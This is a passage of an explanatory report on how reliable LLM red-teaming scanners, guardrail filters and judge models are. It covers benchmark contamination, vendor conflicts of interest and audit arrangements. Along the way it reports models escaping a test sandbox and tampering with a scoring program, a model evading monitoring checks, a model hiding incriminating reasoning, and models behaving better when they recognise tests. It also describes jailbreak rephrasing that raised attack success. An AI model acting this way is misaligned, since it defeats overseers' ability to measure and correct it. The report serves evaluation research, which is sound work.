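| Direct | The test prompts, in any wording | The training data includes garak's DAN prompts | – | Keeping the prompts private |
| Derivative | The material behind the prompts | The shop bases private probes on a published jailbreak paper | A private set | Tracing where the material came from |
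| Temporal | What later became known | A test asks for a software flaw that became public before training ended | Tracing the sources | Using flaws disclosed after training |
| Distributional | The general pattern | New role plays follow the DAN template | Writing prompts after training | Altering the prompts and comparing scores |
| Acquired | Information found during the test | An agent finds the test online | Every safeguard applied to the training data | Restricting access and reading the logs |

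The shop could easily run into the derivative kind. If an employee reads three papers on jailbreaks and writes 100 secret probes based on them, the model may never have seen the probes but may well have learned from the same papers. To check for the distributional kind, the shop can decide in advance on changes that should not affect the result, such as new names or a different setting, and report the scores with and without them. A large difference suggests, but does not prove, that the model has learned the template.

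Restricting an agent's access can also fail. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI, which ran the test, first reported that the models had reached the answers, but an independent investigation concluded that they had been attacking the scoring program. Angulo and colleagues count reaching the answers as contamination, but they treat tampering with a score as a separate problem because it doesn't require knowing the answers.

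Published reports rarely give enough detail to apply this scheme. The team had two outsiders read system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports, and the results cover 38 documents. For the first ability score in each, only 5 percent of the documents fully described the controls against direct contamination, and none addressed all five kinds. The readers often disagreed about whether the acquired kind applied, so that category needs a clearer definition. The team's proposed disclosure form accepts "unknown" with a reason, which is more useful than saying nothing when a tester cannot inspect the training data.

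### Filters that do worse on new prompts

A large drop in performance on new prompts often looks like evidence of contamination. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten protective filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0 percent of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8 percent of the new ones.

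These percentages mix harmful and harmless prompts in very different proportions. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A filter that lets nearly everything through therefore gets many of the public prompts right and hardly any of the new ones, even if it blocks the same share of attacks in both sets. The last two columns below, calculated from Young's totals, include only harmful prompts. The ranges allow for any result on the ten harmless new prompts.

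| Filter | All public prompts correct | All new prompts correct | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard's apparent 26-point drop almost disappears, while Qwen3Guard's remains very large. Something about the new prompts therefore affected Qwen3Guard in particular, but the reason may not be that it was trained on the public ones.

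The new prompts were also less obviously harmful. One of Young's public examples is a request for malware to hijack computers, while one of the new examples is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access). Many operators would want their assistant to answer that question, so a filter that allows it may be applying a different standard from the one used to label the prompt. Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove contamination and that the gap could reflect a difference between the two sets of prompts.

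A model may do well on AdvBench without having seen any of its prompts, because it reacts to their obvious wording. Golchin and Wetter found that AdvBench relies heavily on alarming phrases such as "steal confidential information" and "without getting caught". When they removed such phrases while trying to preserve the intent, the average attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.9 to 87.5 percent.

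In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found a gap that did not depend on leaked attacks. Fomin trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The usual procedure uses prompts from every dataset for both training and testing. In the stricter one, Fomin left a whole dataset out of training and tested on it. No malicious prompt appeared in more than one dataset, so the classifiers could not have seen copies of the omitted dataset's attacks.

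With Llama 3.1 8B, the usual procedure gave an AUC of 0.996 and the stricter one gave 0.912. The AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it misordered about 4 in 1,000 such pairs under the usual procedure and 88 in 1,000 under the stricter one. Across four language models, the stricter procedure lowered the AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

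One likely reason is that datasets have recognisable styles. Another classifier correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6 percent of the time. If every email in the training data comes from a harmless collection, a filter can learn that emails are safe and then miss an attack written as an email. But removing 14 of the features that seemed to identify datasets barely changed the result, and Fomin does not claim that these features caused the gap.

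A filter may do worse on new prompts than on public ones because it trained on the public ones or because the new ones are harder. To tell which, a tester needs new prompts that closely match the public ones in content and explicitness. Testing a second filter, whose developer can show that it never trained on the public prompts, also helps. If both filters' scores drop by the same amount on the new set, the new prompts are probably harder. If only the first filter's score drops, contamination becomes a much better explanation.

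### A filter that fell from 1.000 to 0.000

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report what looks like a clear case of memorisation. They tested a popular filter from the security company Protect AI on 50 prompts generated by a language model, which may have reproduced publicly known attacks. The filter's F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate on a scale from 0 to 1, was 1.000 on these prompts and 0.000 on the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues conclude that the filter had memorised material and failed to generalise to attacks published after its release.

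The second test, however, gave the filter a different task. JailbreakBench's set contains 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, without the tricks that attackers add to get past a model's defences. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a detector of prompt injections and warns that it does not detect jailbreaks. A plain request for malware contains no injection, so the filter is not designed to flag it.

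Fomin tested the same filter on several kinds of prompt. It caught none of the plain harmful requests, 73.6 percent of the jailbreaks, and every attempt to extract a secret password. A score of zero on JailbreakBench is therefore expected whether or not the filter had memorised anything. The dates do not support the memorisation claim either, since 45 of the 100 harmful requests came from older public sets.

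The zero is also odd because the paper's table is supposed to show each filter's best F1 score at any cutoff. With a low enough cutoff, a filter flags everything, which gives an F1 of 0.667 on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The search for the best cutoff must have covered only part of the possible range. GuardNet, the paper's own filter, scored 0.714 on the same set, only slightly better than flagging everything, and wrongly flagged 53 percent of the harmless prompts.

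Seeing test prompts in training may still have helped the filter get a perfect score on the first set. Protect AI trained it partly on public collections, including a set of jailbreaks from which Young's study also took prompts. But with only 50 prompts, a good filter could get them all right without having seen any. Protect AI also reports that the filter caught 99.74 percent of attacks in 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training, while Fomin found that it caught only 8 percent of commands hidden in emails, documents and tool results. The filter's performance clearly depends heavily on the kind of attack, and neither figure measures how much it memorised.

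### Recognising a test without having seen it

Suppose the shop tests its assistant with a database of five customers, all named Test, one of whom has left a bank password in an order note. Even if the model has never seen this scenario, it could infer that no real shop has such a database. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. Keeping the probes out of the training data does not prevent evaluation awareness. Angulo and colleagues exclude it from their five kinds because no information about the answers has leaked.

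OpenAI uses the broader term *metagaming*, borrowed from tabletop games, where it means choosing a move based on knowledge from outside the game. In a model, it means reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring that lies outside the task. The Astra system card uses *oversight gaming* only when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result means. A model that writes "this may be a test" and then does the task as usual is metagaming, but its score can still be valid.

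OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and describes it as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the AI publication Transformer, Astra mentioned being in a test much more often than Sol. Apollo Research, which evaluated Astra before its release, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

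According to the news site Forkast, the UK AI Security Institute had found evidence that Sol anticipated how others might monitor it and took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid those checks. OpenAI also found more metagaming in Sol's written reasoning than in GPT-5.5's. But a model may rightly expect monitoring in ordinary use too, so expecting to be monitored is different from recognising a test.

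These findings come largely from what models write while reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Counts of explicit remarks about being tested may therefore miss many cases, and a lower count would not show that a model had become less aware of tests.

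It is also unclear how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. A model might refuse more often because it expects to be graded, take more risks because it assumes no real person can be hurt, or behave as it would have anyway. Developers still treat bad behaviour in tests as a warning. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

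Test recognition could greatly weaken the evidence from a clean scan. If the shop's assistant passes 300 independent probes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 percent on its failure rate. But if it recognised 240 of them as tests and behaved unusually well on those, only 60 probes show how it normally behaves, and the limit rises to about 5 percent. If it recognised all 300, the scan sets no limit on its failure rate in ordinary use.

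Test recognition is probably less of a problem for jailbreaks than for misbehaviour that no attacker provokes. If an assistant refuses the DAN role play because it looks like a test, it will probably also refuse when a malicious customer pastes the same text. It is much less reassuring when an agent leaves customers' data alone because the database looks fake, since a real database will not.

A tester can measure the effect of test recognition by comparing failure rates on the same task with and without obvious signs of a test. A small difference is hard to interpret because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Replaying real work removes many of these signs. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is better evidence than a pass on an artificial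 scenario, but if the flags depended partly on the models' written reasoning, some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning.

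## Conflicts of interest when vendors build the evaluators

OpenAI built both models in that comparison, chose the tasks and published the result. It may have done all this fairly, but it stood to gain if its newer model came out ahead. A *conflict of interest* exists when someone judging something also benefits from a particular verdict. A referee whose daughter plays for one of the teams has one even if every decision is correct.

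The term "conflict of interest" describes a person's or company's position and doesn't accuse anyone of bias. Knowing who owns what and who pays whom is enough to establish a conflict, but establishing bias requires evidence that the verdicts would have been different without the conflict.

### Who gains from which result

A toolmaker may also make the models that its tool tests. OpenAI owns Promptfoo, so it benefits if the tool finds few failures in GPT models and loses nothing if the tool finds many in Claude or Gemini.

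A company that sells defences has nearly the opposite incentive, to find failures, because each one gives the customer a reason to buy protection. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists several companies that sell both attack and defence tools, including Gray Swan, which offers Shade for testing AI systems and Cygnal for protecting them while they run. Such a company also benefits if its tests stop finding those failures after the customer buys its defence.

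Suppose a company sells both a scanner and a filter, and its scanner sends 100 probes to a shop's AI assistant. The filter can block the tricks used in 80 of the probes but not those in the other 20. The assistant fails half of each group, so the scan reports 50 failures. After the shop buys the filter, only 10 remain, a reduction of 80 percent. If the scanner had sent 20 probes that the filter could block and 80 that it couldn't, 40 failures would have remained, a reduction of 20 percent. Every verdict is correct in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from the choice of probes.

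The party under test may also pay the tester. Enkrypt AI, for example, charges $149 or $1,499 a month for its standard paid plans. A shop that wants to fix its assistant will value a scanner that finds many flaws, but one that needs a clean report to show a business partner may prefer a lenient scanner, and it can cancel its subscription to a strict one. Free tools don't remove this problem, since a shop eager to launch can choose the probes itself.

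Finally, a company may write a comparison of its own product with another, as Promptfoo's co-founder Ian Webster did in *Promptfoo vs Garak*. Researchers are in the same position when they test their own tool against its rivals, as Damianakis and Psounis did with AutoPI. One piece of work can involve more than one conflict. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, took the papers for its audit of public benchmarks from Promptfoo's database.

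### Who owned the tools in late 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for creating "AI coworkers". The companies did not disclose the price, but Promptfoo had raised $23.6 million from investors (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities*, 2026). In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep the tool open source and keep supporting models from many providers.

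Both announcements described the deal as subject to closing conditions, and neither gave a closing date. Promptfoo has since called itself "now part of OpenAI" in its code repository, so the deal has evidently closed. The tool remains under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code.

In June, OpenAI also began closing its own evaluation product. Its guide *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo* (2026) recommends Promptfoo as the replacement and introduces it as an open-source tool, without mentioning who owns it. The guide does advise customers to validate any model judge they recreate in Promptfoo before relying on it.

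| Tool | Owner or developer | What else the company makes or sells |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | GPT models and the Frontier platform |
| garak | NVIDIA | Nemotron models and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding protective filters |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Phi models |
| CyberSecEval | Meta | Llama models and the Llama Guard filter |
| Petri | Developed at Anthropic | Claude models |
| SPLX | Zscaler (purchase announced November 2025) | Security products |
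| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda (purchase announced August 2026) | Enkrypt's own guardrails |
| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike (purchase agreed November 2026, not closed by 9 November) | The Falcon security platform |

The company behind Giskard, the other main scanner, sells a commercial red-teaming platform alongside its free library. According to Webster, users can run NVIDIA's two products, garak and NeMo Guardrails, together to compare how well protective filters work.

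The Dreadnode purchase shows how closely a company can connect attack and defence. CrowdStrike (2026) plans to add Dreadnode's automated testing to Falcon so that customers can find and fix weaknesses before release. CBINEWS's *CrowdStrike收购两家AI安全初创，据报耗资4.95亿美元* (2026) reports that Falcon Guardian, the part of the platform that oversees AI agents, will use Dreadnode's findings to recommend security improvements. This could be very useful to customers, but it also means that the company reporting a weakness can recommend its own product as the fix.

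The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reported that OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, a firm that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software.

### The argument against trusting these tools

In a commentary on the Promptfoo deal, TinyFish argues that developers used the tool because it "belonged to nobody", and points out that nobody has announced a barrier between the open-source project and OpenAI's commercial product. The general argument against tools like this has four premises:

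1. Toolmakers have to make choices that affect the results, such as which attacks to include and which judge to use by default.
2. The tool's owner benefits more from some results than from others.
3. People tend to make choices that suit their employer, often without noticing.
4. Users can't tell when this has happened, because a report does not list the failures that the tool missed.

If all four are true, the argument goes, users cannot trust a tool whose owner has a stake in the result.

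The choice of judge can change the result of a safety evaluation. Wan and colleagues found that changing the judge could reverse which of two Llama models looked safer. Vendors that own evaluators have a stake in how their own models score, though the size of that stake varies. NVIDIA earns most of its money from chips, so a few extra failures in a Nemotron model probably matter less to it than failures in GPT models matter to OpenAI.

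The third premise is a plausible claim about behaviour, but hardly any evidence about red-teaming tools supports it. The fourth is true of a single report but not of the tool, because an auditor can plant flaws in a copy of the shop's assistant and see which ones Promptfoo misses, regardless of who owns Promptfoo.

Even if all four premises held, the conclusion would be too broad, because anyone can check a reported failure against the log, whoever owns the tool. The argument is strongest against reports that find no failures in the owner's products, and against comparisons between those products and a rival's.

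Promptfoo also had conflicts of interest before the sale. It had investors and sold an Enterprise edition, so it had a commercial interest in finding problems that would persuade companies to pay for more testing. The sale added an interest in how OpenAI's models perform.

### Open code

Defenders of vendor-built tools can argue that garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo are open source, so anyone can check them for bias. Public code makes some kinds of interference risky. If OpenAI deleted a probe that made its models look bad, the repository's public history would record the deletion, and users could restore the probe or continue from an older copy.

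But outsiders can't tell from reading open code which probes the vendor chose not to write. Suppose a Promptfoo engineer thinks of an attack that would work especially well on OpenAI's newest model, but a manager assigns the engineer other work. The code would contain no trace of this decision. An outsider could notice the gap only by comparing the tool with a list of attacks from another source, and that list might omit the attack too.

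Some of Promptfoo's attack generation also takes place outside the code that users download. Promptfoo marks certain plugins, its modules for generating attacks, as "remote-only" because they need the company's hosted models. Users can run other scans entirely on their own machines by choosing a local model and switching off remote generation, but according to Promptfoo's *About the Grader*, remote generation produces "significantly better attacks than local models".

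Hosted services also affect who learns about a weakness. Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions* says that ordinary evaluations run on the user's machine, but that Promptfoo may receive data when the user opts into hosted generation or grading. If the shop's assistant runs on a model from an OpenAI rival, information about how that model fails could reach Promptfoo, which OpenAI owns. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used such information to its advantage.

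As a last resort, users could copy the whole project and develop it independently. TinyFish doubts this would be easy, because users would also have to replace a community of 248 contributors.

### Expertise and the need for real findings

Another reply is that model makers know more about attacking models than almost anyone else and have access that outsiders lack. They can inspect a model's internal activity, test it before release and study real conversations.

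Vendors have also published unfavorable results about their own tools, such as Petri's disappointing performance in AuditBench and the weak forecasts for GPT-5.4 from OpenAI's deployment simulation. A company determined to make its tools look good could have left these out.

Expertise makes a company better at finding failures, but it doesn't give the company a reason to publish them. Outsiders can't see any embarrassing results that a company withholds, so a few published ones don't show how often it discloses them. A company's free tool also doesn't give users the company's own access to its models. A business that downloads Promptfoo, for example, can't inspect the internal activity of OpenAI's models.

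The third reply is that these companies need working attacks for their own security. OpenAI announced on 2 November 2026 that researchers from Cathedral, an outside security firm, would join its staff in attacking OpenAI's systems. A company would harm itself if it gave its own security team a scanner that missed serious flaws. Promptfoo also lists OpenAI and Anthropic as users, so someone might soon notice a deliberately weakened version.

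This is a good argument against sabotage, but the public tool may still be weaker than what the company uses internally. A security team can keep its best attacks private, sometimes with good reason, since publishing them would help criminals. Its needs also differ from the shop's. OpenAI's security staff have much more reason to look for ways to steal model weights than to write probes about a shop's refund policy.

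### Judges that favour related models

The best evidence of bias concerns models that act as judges. A judge model shows *self-preference* when it rates its own answers more highly than other judges do, and *family preference* when it does the same for answers from other models by the same developer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, describes a conflict of interest when developers use a model to evaluate safety-filtered versions of itself or its close relatives.

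By default, Promptfoo uses GPT-5 to decide whether each response in a red-team scan passes or fails. GPT-5 is also the default model for writing the attacks, according to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*. If the shop's assistant runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI may have supplied the attacker, the target and the judge. Users can choose another model or give the judge their own instructions. The default judge does not appear to be a result of the deal, because TinyFish's commentary on the purchase describes the tool as "already" using GPT-5 in that role.

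Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested self-preference with eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from doctors. Each then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written them. The researchers measured self-preference for each answer as

average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it.

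Self-preference is measured as how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. If the model puts its answer third and the others put it fifth, the result is +2. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the average effect by 0.09 places. Hiding the names therefore doesn't prevent self-preference, which probably comes from something in the answers themselves, such as their style.

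A scanner's judge usually scores one response at a time instead of ranking several, and the evidence that judges favour their own model is less clear for such scores. When Ansari and colleagues compared scores from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own answers 0.32 points higher than the other judges did, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own 0.75 points lower. Yet Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the others did. Terra probably gives low scores to every model, so a judge can be strict overall and still favour its own model in a comparison.

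A judge that prefers its own family's answers can look biased when those answers are simply better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare pairs of answers. No judge assessed its own text, so the answers from its own family came from related models. The Qwen judge appeared to favour its family by 16 points, giving Qwen's answers 62.0 percent support, with ties counted as half, and the other families' answers 46.0 percent on average. The Yi judge appeared unbiased, giving Yi 49.7 percent and the others 50.1 percent.

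But Qwen's answers were generally stronger and Yi's were weaker, so the researchers compared different judges' support for the same family. The other three judges gave Qwen 54.4 percent and Yi 42.1 percent, and both families received 7.6 points more from their own judge. The difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families, and it remained when the researchers accounted for human judgments of quality on a subset of the answers.

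Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for text from related models. Each token in that text was about twice as predictable to the judges as tokens in other text, and accounting for predictability reduced the estimated preference by 61 percent. The researchers caution that this does not prove familiarity causes the preference.

These judges made other mistakes at least as serious. In 55 percent of the comparisons, they changed their choice when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Not all models show family preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, but Llama 3 8B underrated its own.

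*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Ansari et al., 2026) reports that self-preference persisted even with objective yes-or-no criteria. Detailed instructions for a scanner's judge may therefore not be enough to prevent favouritism.

### Whether this carries over to safety verdicts

Most of these studies compared answers by quality, not harmfulness. A judge that favours a related model's style might rate its harmful answers more leniently, but it might also recognise them more easily. Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' opinions, so their study cannot show whose ranking was most accurate, even for medical answers.

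The closest safety evidence comes from *CAREBench* (2026), a test of risks to children. Its three judges were leading models that it also tested. The researchers found no strong pattern of judges reporting lower failure rates for their own family than for others. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison has the weakness that Awuni and colleagues identified. If a judge is lenient towards a related model that fails often, the model's real failures can hide the leniency. A better test would compare the failure rates that different judges report for the same model.

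If a judge model's preference for its own family does affect safety verdicts, it would matter most in close comparisons. For example, a GPT judge might catch 80 percent of a rival model's failures but only 70 percent of another GPT model's. If both models failed 10 percent of probes, their measured failure rates would be 8 and 7 percent, and the GPT model would rank as safer.

Even without a bias towards its style, a judge could favour a related model because both learned the same policy. A developer may train its models to treat certain requests as acceptable, then use one of them to judge whether another's answers to those requests are harmful. The two models will tend to agree. In Promptfoo, an operator can reduce this risk by writing its own rules for the judge, which take priority over the default criteria.

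Using the same model in training and testing creates a more direct problem. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) discloses that one of its judges came from the same company as two of the systems tested, and that the Claude Opus model that scored answers during safety training later judged the results. A model trained using Opus's scores may do well with Opus as its judge even if other judges would find more failures. Opus's verdicts were very consistent when it judged the same response repeatedly, but this doesn't rule out bias.

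### Evidence about the scanners themselves

There is some evidence that vendor-written comparisons are slanted. Webster's table compares Promptfoo and garak on eight features, and garak has no clear advantage on any of them. Under standards, it lists OWASP's categories and three other frameworks for Promptfoo but only the AI Vulnerability Database for garak, although garak also tags its probes with OWASP categories. Webster also contrasts Promptfoo's "dynamic" attacks with garak's curated library, but Promptfoo includes fixed datasets too, such as HarmBench and Meta's CyberSecEval.

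Webster does recommend garak for testing known types of attack, and much of the description is accurate. However, the comparison doesn't include a test of both tools on the same target, so readers learn which features Promptfoo's co-founder considers important but not which tool finds more flaws.

There is no comparable evidence that ownership has biased a scanner's results. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether Promptfoo finds fewer failures in OpenAI's models than an independent tool does, whether garak favours weaknesses that NeMo Guardrails can block, or whether testers report fewer failures when the party under test pays them. Without such studies, the lack of evidence doesn't show that the results are unbiased.

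A researcher could start by running versions of Promptfoo from before and after March 2026 on the same OpenAI and non-OpenAI models, with the same judge. If the newer version found relatively fewer failures in OpenAI's models, that would justify a closer look. The comparison would work only for attacks that run locally, because downloading an old version of the program does not restore the old hosted service.

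Testing only newer models would not distinguish bias from better defences. Webster and D'Angelo plan to integrate Promptfoo's technology "within the model and infrastructure layers" at OpenAI. If OpenAI uses the tool to find and fix weaknesses in its models, Promptfoo will report fewer failures in them even if nobody has weakened its probes. Its clean reports on those models would have the same limitation as Astra's results against GPT-Red.

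## Who could check the tools, and on what terms

Someone would have to run that comparison of old and new versions of Promptfoo, and readers might wonder whether to trust that person. A sceptic could argue that nobody should rely on a scanner until someone has checked it. But checkers also make mistakes and may have something to gain, so someone else must first check each checker. Because this series of checks never ends, the sceptic concludes that nobody can ever have good reason to rely on a scanner.

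An auditor can test a scanner against evidence that the scanner did not produce, much as people check a kitchen thermometer by putting it in melting ice and seeing whether it reads zero. Such tests are counterexamples to the argument's premise that a check is only as good as the authority of whoever makes it.

Human labels are one source of such evidence, since anyone who doubts a judge's verdicts can read a sample of the responses. Planted flaws are another, since whether a scanner finds them shouldn't depend on who runs the test. Later incidents also help. If a shop's assistant gives a customer someone else's address a week after a clean scan, that is evidence about the scan as well as the assistant.

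All three kinds of evidence can mislead, but they tend to do so for different reasons. People disagree about labels, planted flaws may be unlike natural ones, and incidents come late and help only if somebody notices them. Suppose each has a 20 percent chance of making a bad scanner look good. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three do is 0.8 percent. If the people behind all three think only of the same well-known jailbreaks, that chance could be close to 20 percent. An auditor therefore gains more from a different kind of evidence than from another layer of auditors.

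Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the people who assess AI companies should publish their evidence and methods. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Publishing would let outside scientists tell which assessors are competent and make it harder for companies to get away with using friendly ones. Cotra accepts that readers would still have to trust assessors not to lie outright, but trusting people not to invent data is much easier than trusting their judgement on hard scientific questions.

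### Five arrangements

Several kinds of organisation could collect this evidence about a scanner.

| Arrangement | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Who would usually pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toolmaker publishes its own validation | The judge's errors and the planted flaws that the scanner misses | Results that the maker leaves out | The toolmaker |
| Outside researchers compare scanners | Large differences between tools on the same targets | Changes made after the comparison | The researchers' employer or funder |
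| A third party tests scanners on secret altered systems | Missed flaws that the maker could not prepare for | Kinds of flaw that the third party did not think of | Toolmakers, buyers or a government |
| An accreditation body approves testing laboratories | Poor procedures, and laboratories whose results disagree | Weak probes, if every laboratory uses the same ones | The laboratories, and through them their customers |
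| A rule requires disclosure | Missing checks and conflicts of interest | False statements | Whoever writes the report |

Validation by the tool's maker costs the least, and nobody knows the tool better. PyRIT includes a way to evaluate its own judge model, according to Brokman and colleagues, so users can repeat that part of the validation themselves. But a maker can run many tests and publish only the best results.

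An outside comparison is harder to slant in one tool's favour, but it goes out of date. The Fujitsu team's 2024 results show a buyer that scanners' judges can be poor, but not how good garak's judges are now.

Nobody appears to offer secret tests for language model scanners, though the method is simple. A laboratory could keep 40 altered assistants like the shop's, run each scanner on them and publish how many flaws of each kind it found. The flaws would have to stay secret, which is difficult if a scanner uses its maker's hosted model to write attacks or judge responses. The maker may then receive the altered assistants' answers and could work out the flaws. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) discusses the same difficulty for commercial models, where evaluators want to hide their tests and companies their models, and explores cryptographic and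 hardware-based solutions. A laboratory for scanners could more simply insist on running everything on its own machines, and replace any flaw that might have leaked.

Scores alone can leak information too. Suppose a maker submits 20 versions of a scanner, each with a 75 percent chance of detecting each of 36 flaws. If the detections are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 88 percent on average, by luck. The maker could then advertise that version. The laboratory can prevent this by limiting the number of submissions and publishing every result.

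### A pass mark for each kind of flaw

Brokman and colleagues want regulators to set minimum requirements for scanners. Under their proposal, a scanner would not qualify for detecting a group of vulnerabilities if its judge fell below a set accuracy for that group, even if the scanner had probes for it.

In the 2026 comparison by Erez and colleagues, garak would have met an 80 percent threshold for Leak Replay but not for malware requests. The shop would then write "not tested" beside malware in its report instead of giving a success rate that means very little.

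But overall accuracy is a poor basis for the rule, because a judge that never flags anything looks accurate when failures are rare. A regulator should set separate limits for the true positive rate and the false positive rate, and should ask for enough labels to measure both. If a judge catches 45 of 50 real failures, its true positive rate is 90 percent, but the margin of error runs from about 79 to 96 percent, so 50 failures are not quite enough to show that this judge catches at least 80 percent.

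The rule also doesn't test the probes, so a scanner that sends only greetings could qualify for every category if it had an excellent judge. Requiring the scanner to find, say, eight of ten planted flaws in each category would test the probes and the judge together.

Brokman and colleagues also propose a shared platform where developers upload and compare their scanners. They want its tests to change as attacks change. Otherwise, developers would tune their scanners to the platform, as model developers can tune a filter to a public benchmark.

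### Disputes over antivirus tests

Makers of antivirus software have faced independent tests for decades, and their disputes with testers suggest what a laboratory that tests scanners should expect. In 2015, three testing organisations, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, withdrew certifications from the Chinese company Qihoo 360. Qihoo had submitted a version that used a detection engine from another company, Bitdefender. That engine was off by default in the version most customers used, so the tests had correctly measured a product that few people were running.

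A laboratory can avoid this problem by downloading the scanner as an ordinary customer would, but using the default settings can lead to other disputes. In 2017, CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs, a testing company, to stop it from publishing results for the Falcon security platform. The court refused, but in a 2019 settlement NSS retracted the results and said that its testing had been incomplete and that it had not configured the product properly.

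A maker whose scanner does badly could easily raise the same complaint, since garak's developers point out that every user configures a run differently. The laboratory could let the maker approve the settings before the test without revealing the planted flaws. It could also publish results for the default settings, which the shop will probably use.

In 2018, NSS sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, whose members include both software makers and testers. NSS alleged that the companies had conspired to shut out testers who did not follow the organisation's standard, and objected to licences that restricted testing. It later dropped the case, so no court decided whether the claim was true. Still, companies that help write the rules for testing their own products may exclude unwelcome tests along with incompetent ones. Open-source scanners are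 easier for outsiders to test. Promptfoo's licence, for example, lets anyone test the code without asking, although OpenAI could still refuse a tester access to the hosted parts.

### What evaluation reports leave out

Disclosure rules cost less than a laboratory and would help readers judge the other arrangements. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form to accompany any evaluation of an AI system. The form covers who did the evaluation, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the client selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

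The team then looked for this information in 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside organisations. All 20 described their procedures at least in outline, and 18 mentioned some limitations. Only seven gave details of the evaluators' access or resources, such as computing power or time. Only three disclosed anything about conflicts of interest, contracts or how the developer chose the evaluators. Those disclosures were mostly about the people who took the tests for comparison with the model, not the main evaluators.

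None of the 20 stated what would make its findings obsolete. For the shop, such a statement could be one line: "This result no longer applies if the supplier changes the model or the assistant gains a new tool." Without it, a manager may rely on a scan run before the assistant could issue refunds.

The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report that explains why nobody reviewed it gets full marks for review. The form was designed for evaluations in general. A version for scanners should also ask for the tool's version number, the number of tries per goal, the judge's error rates on this target, and the share of planted flaws the scanner found. The shop would have learned more from these details than readers could learn from most of the reports in the sample.

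Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work on evaluations or related policy. Several said that the field judges evaluators informally, by their reputation and earlier work. This may be adequate while there are few evaluators and everyone in the field knows them, but the shop's owner doesn't know them.

### What official standards ask for

The main official documents mostly concern models and the organisations that build or use them. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, has some of the most direct advice about tools. It recommends that organisations document the tools they use in testing and evaluate whether their testing methods are effective. It is voluntary and doesn't specify how effective a method has to be.

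OWASP publishes lists of risks and guidance on testing, which are also voluntary. Brokman and colleagues note that OWASP's reports from late 2024 put scanners in a category called "LLM Automated Benchmarking". The category describes what the tools are for, not how well they work. A scanner that "covers the OWASP Top 10" has probes with those ten labels, which doesn't mean that OWASP has certified it.

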